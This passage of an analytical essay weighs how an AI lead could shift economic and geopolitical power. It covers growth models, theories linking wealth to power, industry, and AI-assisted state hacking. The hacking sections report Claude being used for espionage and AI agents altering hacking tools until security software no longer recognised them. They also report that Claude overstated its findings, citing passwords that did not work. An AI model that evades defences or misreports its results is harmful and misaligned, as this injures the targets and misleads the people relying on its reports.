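A leader that deploys AI quickly will probably run short of chips or electricity. The model then limits deployment to what the hardware can support, and the reinvestment loop widens the gap if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). In the flywheel example, μ is 0.1 and λ₃ is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09, the right side is 0.02, and the gap still widens. A hardware shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead, because the richer bloc can afford to build more hardware. Slow investment in other capital delays the income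 gap without removing its cause.

A technology gap can also widen without either loop if λ₁ is positive, because better AI then directly helps the leader build even better AI. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

### What the RAND simulations show

Nobody knows the real values of these quantities, so Sytsma varied them across 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The leader had a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months, and investment in capital responded either quickly or slowly. Sytsma drew values for most other quantities at random from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely.

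About 79% of the runs ended in a decisive economic advantage, and in the other 21% the gap tended to close. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. That would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years. In another 28%, the gap widened without reaching 100-fold. These runs also counted as decisive, although the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

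A longer head start made little difference to whether the gap widened, but it made extreme gaps more common. When investment was fast, the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a 24-month one.

These percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The most important is the range for λ₁, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive, and in this model a positive λ₁ is enough by itself to make the gap widen. Most of the runs therefore had an intelligence explosion built in. If the range had stopped at 0.10, only a quarter of the runs would have had one built in.

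The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on guesses. Sytsma assumed that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress affects the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up is unavailable to the follower. The ranges for β and ρ, which have no historical precedent, run from zero to one. Sampling evenly from these ranges can show which combinations lead to divergence, but it provides no evidence about which combination is correct.

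Of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. The reinvestment loop drove 80 of the other 82, and the deployment loop drove only two, partly because rapid deployment usually ran into hardware limits. About 1,500 runs probably started with a negative λ₁, so only around one in 18 of those produced a 100-fold gap. In the model, a country can pull far ahead without an intelligence explosion, but only with an unusual combination of strong feedbacks.

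Sytsma also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its hardware construction. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to limit the spread of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

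| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. Strong denial worked better when it began earlier, and starting well before the fivefold gap prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes that involved an intelligence explosion. But the figures for runs without an explosion come from only about 80 cases, and the model doesn't cover whether the follower could carry out the policy. To do so, a bloc with a fifth of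 the leader's income would need control over something that the leader's chip supply depends on.

The model also leaves out alliances and trade in goods, and its feedbacks stay equally strong however large the gap becomes. If copying became easier as the follower fell further behind, the gap might grow very large and then stop growing. Most importantly, Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work. In an appendix that relaxes this assumption, a decisive economic advantage remains possible, but extra AI adds less to output as long as human work matters.

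### Why many economists expect slower growth

Human work may matter for a long time, because an economy needs many different tasks and a shortage of one can hold back the rest. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the tasks that hold back the others "weak links". For example, perfect diagnostic software does not help a hospital with too few nurses treat many more patients.

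Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The preferred value is 0.3, which means that tasks are poor substitutes. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so at that value, making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by slightly less than a fifth. These results depend heavily on σ. For cognitive work, output would rise by 50% if σ were 0.5 and would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

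The formula compares two moments and leaves out the effects of faster research and investment, so Jones and Tonetti also simulated growth over time, with AI helping to produce both goods and new ideas. In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

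Past technologies also give reason for caution. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes an article by Charles Jones, who points out that American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers transformed daily life without changing that long-run rate. An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. This precedent is limited because none of these technologies could do nearly all human work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which would delay the largest gains.

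Forecasts of AI's effect on growth over the coming decade differ widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model projected that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% in total by 2035. The OECD expects a larger effect, with AI adding 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it.

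*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a gain of about 20% over ten years by changing one number in Acemoglu's method. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by the average productivity gain on those tasks (175%) and by labor's share of costs (57%). Acemoglu used a productivity gain of 27%, from early studies of call centers and writing tasks. The higher figure is a projection of how much more useful AI will become as models improve, so it may be closer to what newer models can do. But the calculation counts every exposed task, whereas Acemoglu thinks most of them have low value, can't yet be automated reliably, or both.

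Karger and colleagues also surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, reports that the median respondent in every group expected annual US growth of 2.5%, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts. When asked to suppose that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists still expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. Their reasons for caution included slow adoption, an aging population, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies.

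The survey ended before most of the AI progress of 2026, but faster progress alone may not change the forecasts much, because the respondents disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about when it would arrive. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, for example, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding, yet consider growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and 4% to 5% more reasonable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10% to 15%.

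Growth of 4% to 5% would be historic for a rich country, but it would not leave a rival far behind. If the leader grew at 4.5% a year for 15 years and its rival at 2.5%, the leader's economy would grow by about a third relative to the rival's, for example from 1.7 times its size to 2.3 times. Even this assumes that the rival gains little from its own AI, which is unlikely if its models are only months behind. Weak links would narrow the difference further, because slightly better models won't help the leader much if both countries are short of nurses and electricians.

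Davidson's argument for Forethought requires AI to take over physical as well as cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti, who are more cautious, also find that growth explodes once machines can do every task. They disagree about how soon that could happen, and we can't tell from current growth figures who is right, because in the version of Jones and Tonetti's model that continues past trends, futures with and without full automation look almost the same for 75 years. The spread of robots into physical work and the time robot factories take to build more of themselves would be better early signs.

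Full automation would still not be enough if other countries achieved it soon afterwards. In Sytsma's runs with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold income gap. A country now months ahead would have to keep its rivals from catching up for most of that time.

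## Does a larger and more automated economy give a state power over others?

Faster growth from AI would make a country richer, but the extra money would give its government power only if that money changed what other governments did. Most scholars who link wealth to power are thinking of wealth that pays for armed forces, so their theories apply only partly to a country that gets richer without buying more weapons.

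### From wealth to armies

The historian Paul Kennedy made the best-known case for a link between economic size and power in his 1987 book *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. He argued that economies grow at different rates, partly because new technologies help some societies more than others. A state that grows faster can pay for stronger forces, and over decades it rises among the great powers. An older leading power may then have more commitments than it can afford, which Kennedy called imperial overstretch.

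Kennedy did not think the link between economic size and power was automatic. *Understretch*, a chapter on the limits of economic power, recalls that he warned against "crude economic determinism" and also gave weight to geography, morale and alliances. In a later essay, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, Kennedy (2023) conceded that shifts in relative GDP were not, for the moment, directly changing the order of states at the top. He thought that China's economy might already be larger than America's, but that the United States still had considerable advantages in aircraft carriers, submarines, overseas bases and nuclear weapons. He described Japan and the European Union, both rich, as in genteel retirement.

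### Why gross output can mislead

In the mid-19th century, China's economy was larger than Britain's, but Britain won both Opium Wars. Most of what China produced went to keeping its huge population alive. The political scientist Michael Beckley therefore proposes measuring a country's net resources. He subtracts each country's liabilities from its assets, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of his book. A large population can produce and fight, but its government must also feed, police and care for it before spending anything abroad.

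As a shortcut, Beckley multiplies GDP, which reflects a country's size, by GDP per head, which reflects its efficiency:

GDP × (GDP / population) = GDP² / population

Japan in the early 1990s is a useful test, because many Americans had feared that it would overtake them. According to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on his book, Japan had about half of America's population, and its GDP per head peaked at around 85% of the American level. Its total GDP was therefore about 0.43 of America's (0.5 × 0.85). Multiplying that by relative GDP per head again gives its score on Beckley's measure, about 0.36 of America's (0.43 × 0.85).

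Ding also puts Japan's total GDP at 71% of America's. The two figures must use different price bases, since a country with half of America's population and 71% of its output would have been richer per head. The higher figure fits market exchange rates when the yen was strong, and the lower one fits an adjustment for what money buys in each country. The choice of price base greatly changes the result, both for Japan then and for China now. The table gives each country's figures as a fraction of America's. For China, the first row uses Ding's GDP estimate, and the second uses International Monetary Fund figures that put its price-adjusted GDP about 30% above America's.

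| Country and price basis | Total GDP | GDP per head | Beckley's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, early 1990s, market exchange rates | 0.71 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| Japan, early 1990s, adjusted for prices | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| China, 2025, market exchange rates | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| China, 2025, adjusted for prices | 1.30 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The price-adjusted results are more believable than those at market exchange rates, which would have made Japan America's equal even though it depended on American troops for its defense, and would give China today about a tenth of America's power. *Economic capability 2035* (2026), from Australia's Lowy Institute, applies Beckley's formula to forecasts for 2035 and also adjusts for prices. The institute gives the result less than 1% of the weight in its overall index of power.

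Beckley's measure multiplies GDP by GDP per head, so growth without extra people raises both numbers. If AI made a country's economy a third larger relative to a rival's and neither population changed, its relative score would rise by 78%. That may overstate the gain. The measure uses high output per head as a sign that a country has plenty to spare, but an automated economy would have to replace its chips and robots every few years, and GDP does not subtract that cost.

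### Does it matter who invents a technology?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that which country gains most from a technological revolution depends more on how widely the technology spreads through the economy than on who dominates the most important new industries, or "leading sectors", as an older theory holds. He argues this at least for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well with other inventions. Ordinary companies can adopt such a technology only if they can hire people who know how to apply it, so Ding puts most weight on education and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

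Britain fits this account. During the First Industrial Revolution, its mechanics' institutes held night lectures, and its trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. Machinery spread through many industries, and Britain became the most productive economy. But British inventors had also developed much of the machinery, so the effect of adoption cannot be separated from that of invention in this case.

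The United States and Germany provide a better test. In the late 19th century, Germany had the top chemists and the leading chemical industry. American companies spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across manufacturing and used basic chemical processes in many industries, and the United States took the lead in productivity. Under a theory based on leading sectors, we would have expected Germany to take that lead. Ding finds a similar pattern a century later, when Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics but computers spread faster through the American economy.

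David Kang, a political scientist who took part in the roundtable, offers a simpler explanation for Japan. He argues that it had too few people to match the United States in economic size, however well it used computers. Ding replies that he is comparing productivity as well as size, and that Japan came close enough to be a real challenger. Kang's objection also applies to Germany, which had fewer people than the United States, less land and a smaller home market. A huge market makes mass production profitable, so America might have pulled ahead even with worse technical schools.

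Other contributors doubt that the theory helps with forecasting. Daniel Drezner points out that a general-purpose technology may take decades to raise productivity and is hard to identify in advance. Ding answers that there are early signs, such as mentions of the technology in patents from many different fields. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen think Ding pays too little attention to countries' dependence on foreign suppliers and platforms. They also ask whether AI might be a special case, because it replaces workers faster and could spread by replicating itself.

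Germany also shows that a state can be powerful without winning the contest for productivity leadership that Ding describes. It lost that contest but was still strong enough to fight coalitions of great powers in two world wars. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book explains how new technology let Britain lead in productivity, and is not an overall explanation of why Britain became a great power.

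### What AI has done to the two economies so far

Ding expects the United States to be better than China at spreading AI, because it is better placed to employ computer scientists and AI specialists throughout its economy, while China lags in software engineering skills and in companies' use of digital technology. Data on adoption do not yet settle this. CFR's *AI’s Economic Winners* cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, neither of which leads in developing models. China's official internet information center, CNNIC, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 36% of the population and twice as many as six months earlier. Microsoft and CNNIC define and count users differently, so their figures cannot be compared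 to tell which country is ahead.

The number of users is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. A European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, which CFR also cites, found that most used AI to some extent but only 7% used it significantly. A country may gain more from a few companies rebuilding their operations around AI than from everybody occasionally asking a chatbot for help.

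In 2024, American private investment in AI was nearly 12 times China's $9.3 billion, according to Stanford figures that CFR cites. The comparison leaves out much of the Chinese government's spending, which is estimated at $900 billion over a decade for AI, quantum technology and biotechnology combined. Since 2024, the largest American technology companies have greatly increased their spending on data centers.

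Such spending raises GDP before AI has made anything more efficient, because building a data center adds to GDP whether or not anyone later puts it to good use. Higher productivity would be better evidence, but CFR describes productivity gains from using AI as a hope, not yet a certainty.

Even a rise in productivity would be hard to attribute to AI. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that American productivity growth had picked up four or five years earlier, before generative AI could have caused it, and that the reasons would not be clear for years. He also said that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to show, which is what one would expect at this stage if Ding is right about long delays, but also if AI never has much effect.

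Faster American growth would not necessarily mean that the United States was gaining on China. The Chinese government aims to double GDP per head between 2020 and 2035, which CFR calculates will require average growth of nearly 4.2% a year from 2026. The economists and AI experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected only about 2.5% a year for the United States.

### Ships, batteries and chips

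A software company can increase its output by renting more computing power, but a shipyard needs docks, steel, electricity, and people or machines that can weld. If design makes up a tenth of the cost of a ship, an AI that designs ships for free lowers the cost by at most a tenth. To turn a lead in AI into industrial dominance, a state would also have to build factories, power plants and robots.

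China starts far ahead in most of these. It accounts for nearly 30% of world manufacturing, against about a sixth for the United States, according to World Bank data. It builds more than half of the world's commercial ships by tonnage and over three-quarters of its lithium-ion batteries, and it generates twice as much electricity as the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 industrial robots installed in Chinese factories in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined, compared with about 34,000 in American factories. Chinese companies made more than half of the robots installed in China, so foreign suppliers could not easily stop the expansion.

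America's lead in models is small by comparison, and many factories can do without the newest model. The lead would be worth more if the newest models let robots do jobs that older ones could not, such as wiring a ship or repairing unfamiliar machinery. American companies would then have a reason to buy robots much faster. If they doubled their installations every year while China's stayed at the 2024 level, they would pass China's annual total in the fourth year and its stock of more than two million working robots in the sixth.

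Chips are different because neither the United States nor China controls the whole supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. TSMC has committed $165 billion to factories in Arizona, but analysts expect the United States to have about 28% of advanced chip production by 2032. China lacks the most advanced chips but refines most of the rare earths and other minerals that chipmakers need.

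The United States can make up for some of its industrial weakness through its allies. South Korea and Japan build most of the commercial ships that China does not, and Germany and Japan make advanced machinery. American AI could raise output in their factories sooner than the United States could build new factories of its own. The allies would then own much of the added capacity, and Washington would have to persuade them to use it for common purposes. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can’t Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025) similarly describes the AI race as "layered atop" existing structures of power.

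### How wealth acts on other states

Financial pressure can work within weeks. In 1956, Britain and France invaded Egypt to take back the Suez Canal, and investors began selling the pound. The United States refused to support the currency, or to let the International Monetary Fund do so, until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain stopped fighting within days and left Egypt before the end of the year. It gave way despite having nuclear weapons, because it had few reserves, a fixed exchange rate and nobody else to borrow from. The same threat would have had little effect on the Soviet Union, which hardly used Western finance.

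Restricting access to a market is slower and often fails. From 2020, China blocked or taxed Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. Many exporters found other customers, Australia kept its policies, and China had lifted most of the restrictions by 2024. A well-known database of 115 cases of economic sanctions lists 40 as successes, but the political scientist Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), accepted only five. He argued that in some cases force had produced the result, and in others the target had never made the concession. Both counts leave out threats that worked before anyone imposed sanctions, so they may understate the power of a large market.

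Moderate growth would only slightly strengthen a state's threats to close its market to others. If a country produces a quarter of the world's output and grows by a third relative to the rest of the world, its share rises to about 31%. A trading partner that divided its exports among countries in proportion to their output would then sell it 31% of those exports instead of 25%. Losing that market would hurt the partner more than before, but it would still sell most of its exports elsewhere.

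A small economy can have more leverage than a large one if it controls something that others cannot replace. The Netherlands controls the supply of machines that make advanced chips, and China has used export controls on rare earths against the United States, whose economy is larger at market exchange rates. AI could weaken this leverage by helping scientists find substitutes. It could also create more of it, since a government can withhold AI itself.

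Aid and investment usually take years to have an effect. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, which helped governments there recover and tied them more closely to Washington. Smaller sums can change the policy of a poor country faster. Honduras broke off relations with Taiwan and recognized Beijing in 2023, after Taiwan was unwilling to give as much money as Honduras had asked for. A government made richer by AI could outbid its rivals in many such cases. But recipients can take money from both sides, or change sides again when the payments stop.

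A rich country can also influence others through its capacity to rearm. American factories increased production from roughly 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, partly because car companies converted their plants. A rival may therefore avoid a long war with a country that has few weapons but a lot of industry. The threat is much weaker if the rival expects to win in weeks, or if the country's wealth comes mainly from software, because a country cannot convert its data centers into aircraft factories. By this standard, China has more capacity to rearm because of its factories than the United States has because of its AI models.

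### How much would shift without arms?

Japan came close to being a natural experiment in whether wealth gives a state power without military strength. In the 1990s it was the world's largest creditor and, in most years, its largest aid donor, while its constitution and politics limited its armed forces. It gained influence in Asia and in international banks, but this shifted the balance of power only marginally. In the 1980s it had limited its car exports under American pressure, partly because it needed the American market and American protection. It also paid about $13 billion toward the 1991 Gulf War but had little say in how the war was fought.

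A country that grew rich through AI without spending the new wealth on arms would probably gain more power over other states than Japan did, if it already had strong forces and did not depend on another state for protection. The United States and China both meet these conditions. The growth most economists expect could give the leader much more power over small countries that rely on it for loans, investment or export markets, usually over years. Its added power over a nuclear-armed state with its own industry and other trading partners would probably be marginal. Dominating such a state would require something like the runaway growth in the most extreme economic models, and even then the poorer state would keep its nuclear weapons.

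Economic gains can outlast a lead in models, which rivals can erase in months. A factory, a power grid or a trained workforce can last for decades. If the United States used a brief AI lead to rebuild its industry, it could keep much of the benefit after Chinese models had caught up. It would lose most of the advantage if it used the lead mainly to sell software that competitors soon matched.

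## How far could AI hacking by intelligence agencies shift the balance of power?

Hacking can change how other states behave faster than wealth, which usually takes years, and it needs neither factories nor a large staff. Intelligence agencies break into foreign computers mainly to steal secrets, such as a ministry's negotiating position or the design of a missile. They also try to stay inside for months or years so they can keep reading or use their access in a crisis. More rarely, they sabotage the equipment those computers control.

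Hacking takes skilled people's time, because someone has to study the target, find a weakness, work out how to use it, move through the network unnoticed and decide which files matter. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) says that in cyber warfare "skill is the weapon". A hacking tool stops working once defenders learn of the flaw behind it and repair their systems, so an agency needs its experts to keep finding new flaws. An agency can hire only so many experts, so it gains if AI can do part of their work.

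If AI takes over a share *a* of the work and people do the rest as slowly as before, the same staff can run 1/(1 − a) times as many operations. That is five times as many if AI does 80% of the work, ten times at 90%, and 100 times at 99%. The few tasks that still need a person limit the gain, much as weak links limit economic growth.

### How much of the work AI has taken over

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided which data to take. In one sequence, the model worked for one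 to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its results and giving approval.

If AI saved the group's staff the same share of their time, they could have run five to ten times as many operations. But the group got into only a handful of its targets. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. They relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. AI let them do more work, but little that an experienced team could not have done. Anthropic is the only source for these figures, and it could see only what the group did with Claude.

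Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later case, in which a Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its AI agents watched for signs that security software had recognized the group's tools, then altered the tools until the software no longer did. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognize their tools, but this now delays a capable attacker much less. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, as well as the software development kit for a drone's vision system.

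Both groups used American models, and Anthropic found no evidence that the Russian group used its most capable models. Russia is not among the leading developers of AI, yet its spies gained from AI by using a foreign company's service. Much of the benefit in these cases therefore did not depend on having a lead in AI, and the leading country was supplying the technology to its rivals.

More recent attributions are less detailed. PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026) reports that American officials think China-affiliated hackers using AI were most likely responsible for recent breaches at the CIA and FBI. In October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), the FBI and others issued an advisory describing hackers linked to the Chinese government as combining automated and hands-on methods. That fits the division of labor that Anthropic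 saw a year earlier.

### What the tests of Claude Mythos measured

Anthropic limited the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Because each of these tasks tests only a few skills, AISI had also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

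In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

AISI also measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, a rate that would increase the length almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could no longer measure the newest models precisely, because they completed nearly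 all of its longest tasks.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than most real espionage targets. They had no staff looking for intruders, and the models started each test inside the network and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A foreign ministry or a weapons laboratory is more likely to be well defended.

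Experts disagree about whether Mythos was a sudden jump. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) argued that the model's abilities followed a long trend. It was testimony to Congress by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. Meserole also noted that AI systems had been finding unknown flaws in widely used software since 2024.

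Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, whereas Meserole's examples mostly concern writing software and finding flaws. Epoch AI's evidence on finding flaws is closer to Meserole's view. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had already used several AI tools when they tried Mythos, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mythos may therefore have been a jump in exploiting flaws but a smaller advance in finding them. An attacker needs both abilities, so a jump in the weaker one could still make many more attacks possible.

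### How American agencies have used Mythos

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, citing two sources. Most other organizations with access were using it to look for flaws in their own systems. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the NSA first tried the model on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive operations. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the NSA and CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, tested Mythos for cyber defense and digital espionage.

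The report that the NSA is using Anthropic's Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations comes from a single Financial Times investigation, which several other outlets repeated. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* says the investigation relies on unnamed people and describes about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. TechSpot adds that it is unclear whether the NSA has used the model in live operations. Neither the agency nor Anthropic had publicly confirmed the arrangement when WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) appeared in June.

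Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". The journalist who quoted Warner later explained that this was an exercise the government had authorized on its own networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Many people on social media had taken the quote to mean that the model had hacked the agency. Tom's Hardware notes that the testers had paired Mythos with other tools.

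Government networks did badly in such exercises long before AI could hack. BRG's *Nervous System* recounts how, in a 1997 war game called Eligible Receiver, NSA staff playing foreign hackers did major simulated damage to American systems. The speed Warner described is new, but without details of the test, it is hard to compare with what a foreign agency could do from outside.

### The patching window

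A model can find the same flaws for a software's owner as it can for an attacker. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, through a program called Project Glasswing. The program began with about 40 organizations, and Anthropic added roughly 150 more in over 15 countries in June 2026. WinBuzzer reports that participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then.

Public records also show a sharp rise in the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organizations. Epoch AI counted 142% more in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Funding may explain part of the increase, because Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on using them.

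In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, Matthew Ferren, who previously worked on cyber strategy at the US Defense Department, describes the government's original plan. American companies and agencies would fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries obtained equally good models. The time available depends on how far behind the adversaries are. If defenders need five months to fix most of the serious flaws in a system, they finish three months before a rival that is eight months behind catches up, but a rival only three months behind can attack for two months before they are done. Ferren notes that unauthorized users had reportedly already gained access to restricted models, so defenders may have less time than the gap between the two countries' own models suggests.

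Ferren wants as many defenders as possible to have these tools, even if some attackers obtain them too. He argues that attackers will eventually get such models anyway, and that an organization without access cannot use the time before then to prepare. He also wants the government to help arrange security testing for open-source software and industrial control systems, which get too little attention. AI companies planning to go public may become less willing to subsidize defenders' access to their models, and he thinks the government should provide targeted funding if that happens.

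On August 27, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organizations published an open letter on cyber defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* reports that the signatories expected more AI attacks, and more complicated ones, within months. They urged governments and companies to use the "defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that had built up over years. Some signatories sell the tools they recommend, but they also have to defend their own systems.

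Finding software flaws has become easier more quickly than installing the repairs has. Hospitals, water companies and local governments often have few technical staff, and some industrial equipment runs for decades with hardly any updates. Rapid patching can also break systems. In November 2026, a series of outages hit American companies and agencies, including the NSA. According to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026), officials had not linked any of them to cyberattacks. The US director of national intelligence said the NSA's outage was caused by patching flaws that AI had found, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026).

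A successful patching campaign by American companies also leaves American spies with fewer flaws to use. Chinese and Russian ministries run some of the same software as the US government, so a public patch protects all of them. But an agency that keeps a flaw secret so that it can spy leaves its own country exposed until someone else finds and reports the flaw. The United States therefore can't get the full benefit of its lead for both defense and espionage.

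### Do cheap tools favor small states?

Oesch and colleagues at the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory argue that AI could narrow the gap in power between small and large states. Nuclear weapons required huge, centralized projects, but much AI software is free to download, and a small state can rent the computing power. That state could use "good-enough" AI to steal data or damage a larger country's infrastructure. In 2025, the researchers thought a single AI agent able to replace a skilled person was probably a decade or more away. The tests of Mythos suggest that AI could replace a skilled person on many hacking tasks about a year later.

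The open-source tool ARTEX shows how quickly such abilities can spread. Its Chinese developer released it in summer 2026 to test network security, and it can turn any large language model into an automated hacking system. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that criminals and states used it to break into government agencies and dozens of other sectors, and that some intruders gained privileged access in less than three hours. According to the FBI alert, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

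The developer removed ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies continued to spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 exposed control panels for the tool, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belong to researchers and professional testers. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that by December the FBI was advising organizations to contain such attacks automatically, since a person may be too slow to respond.

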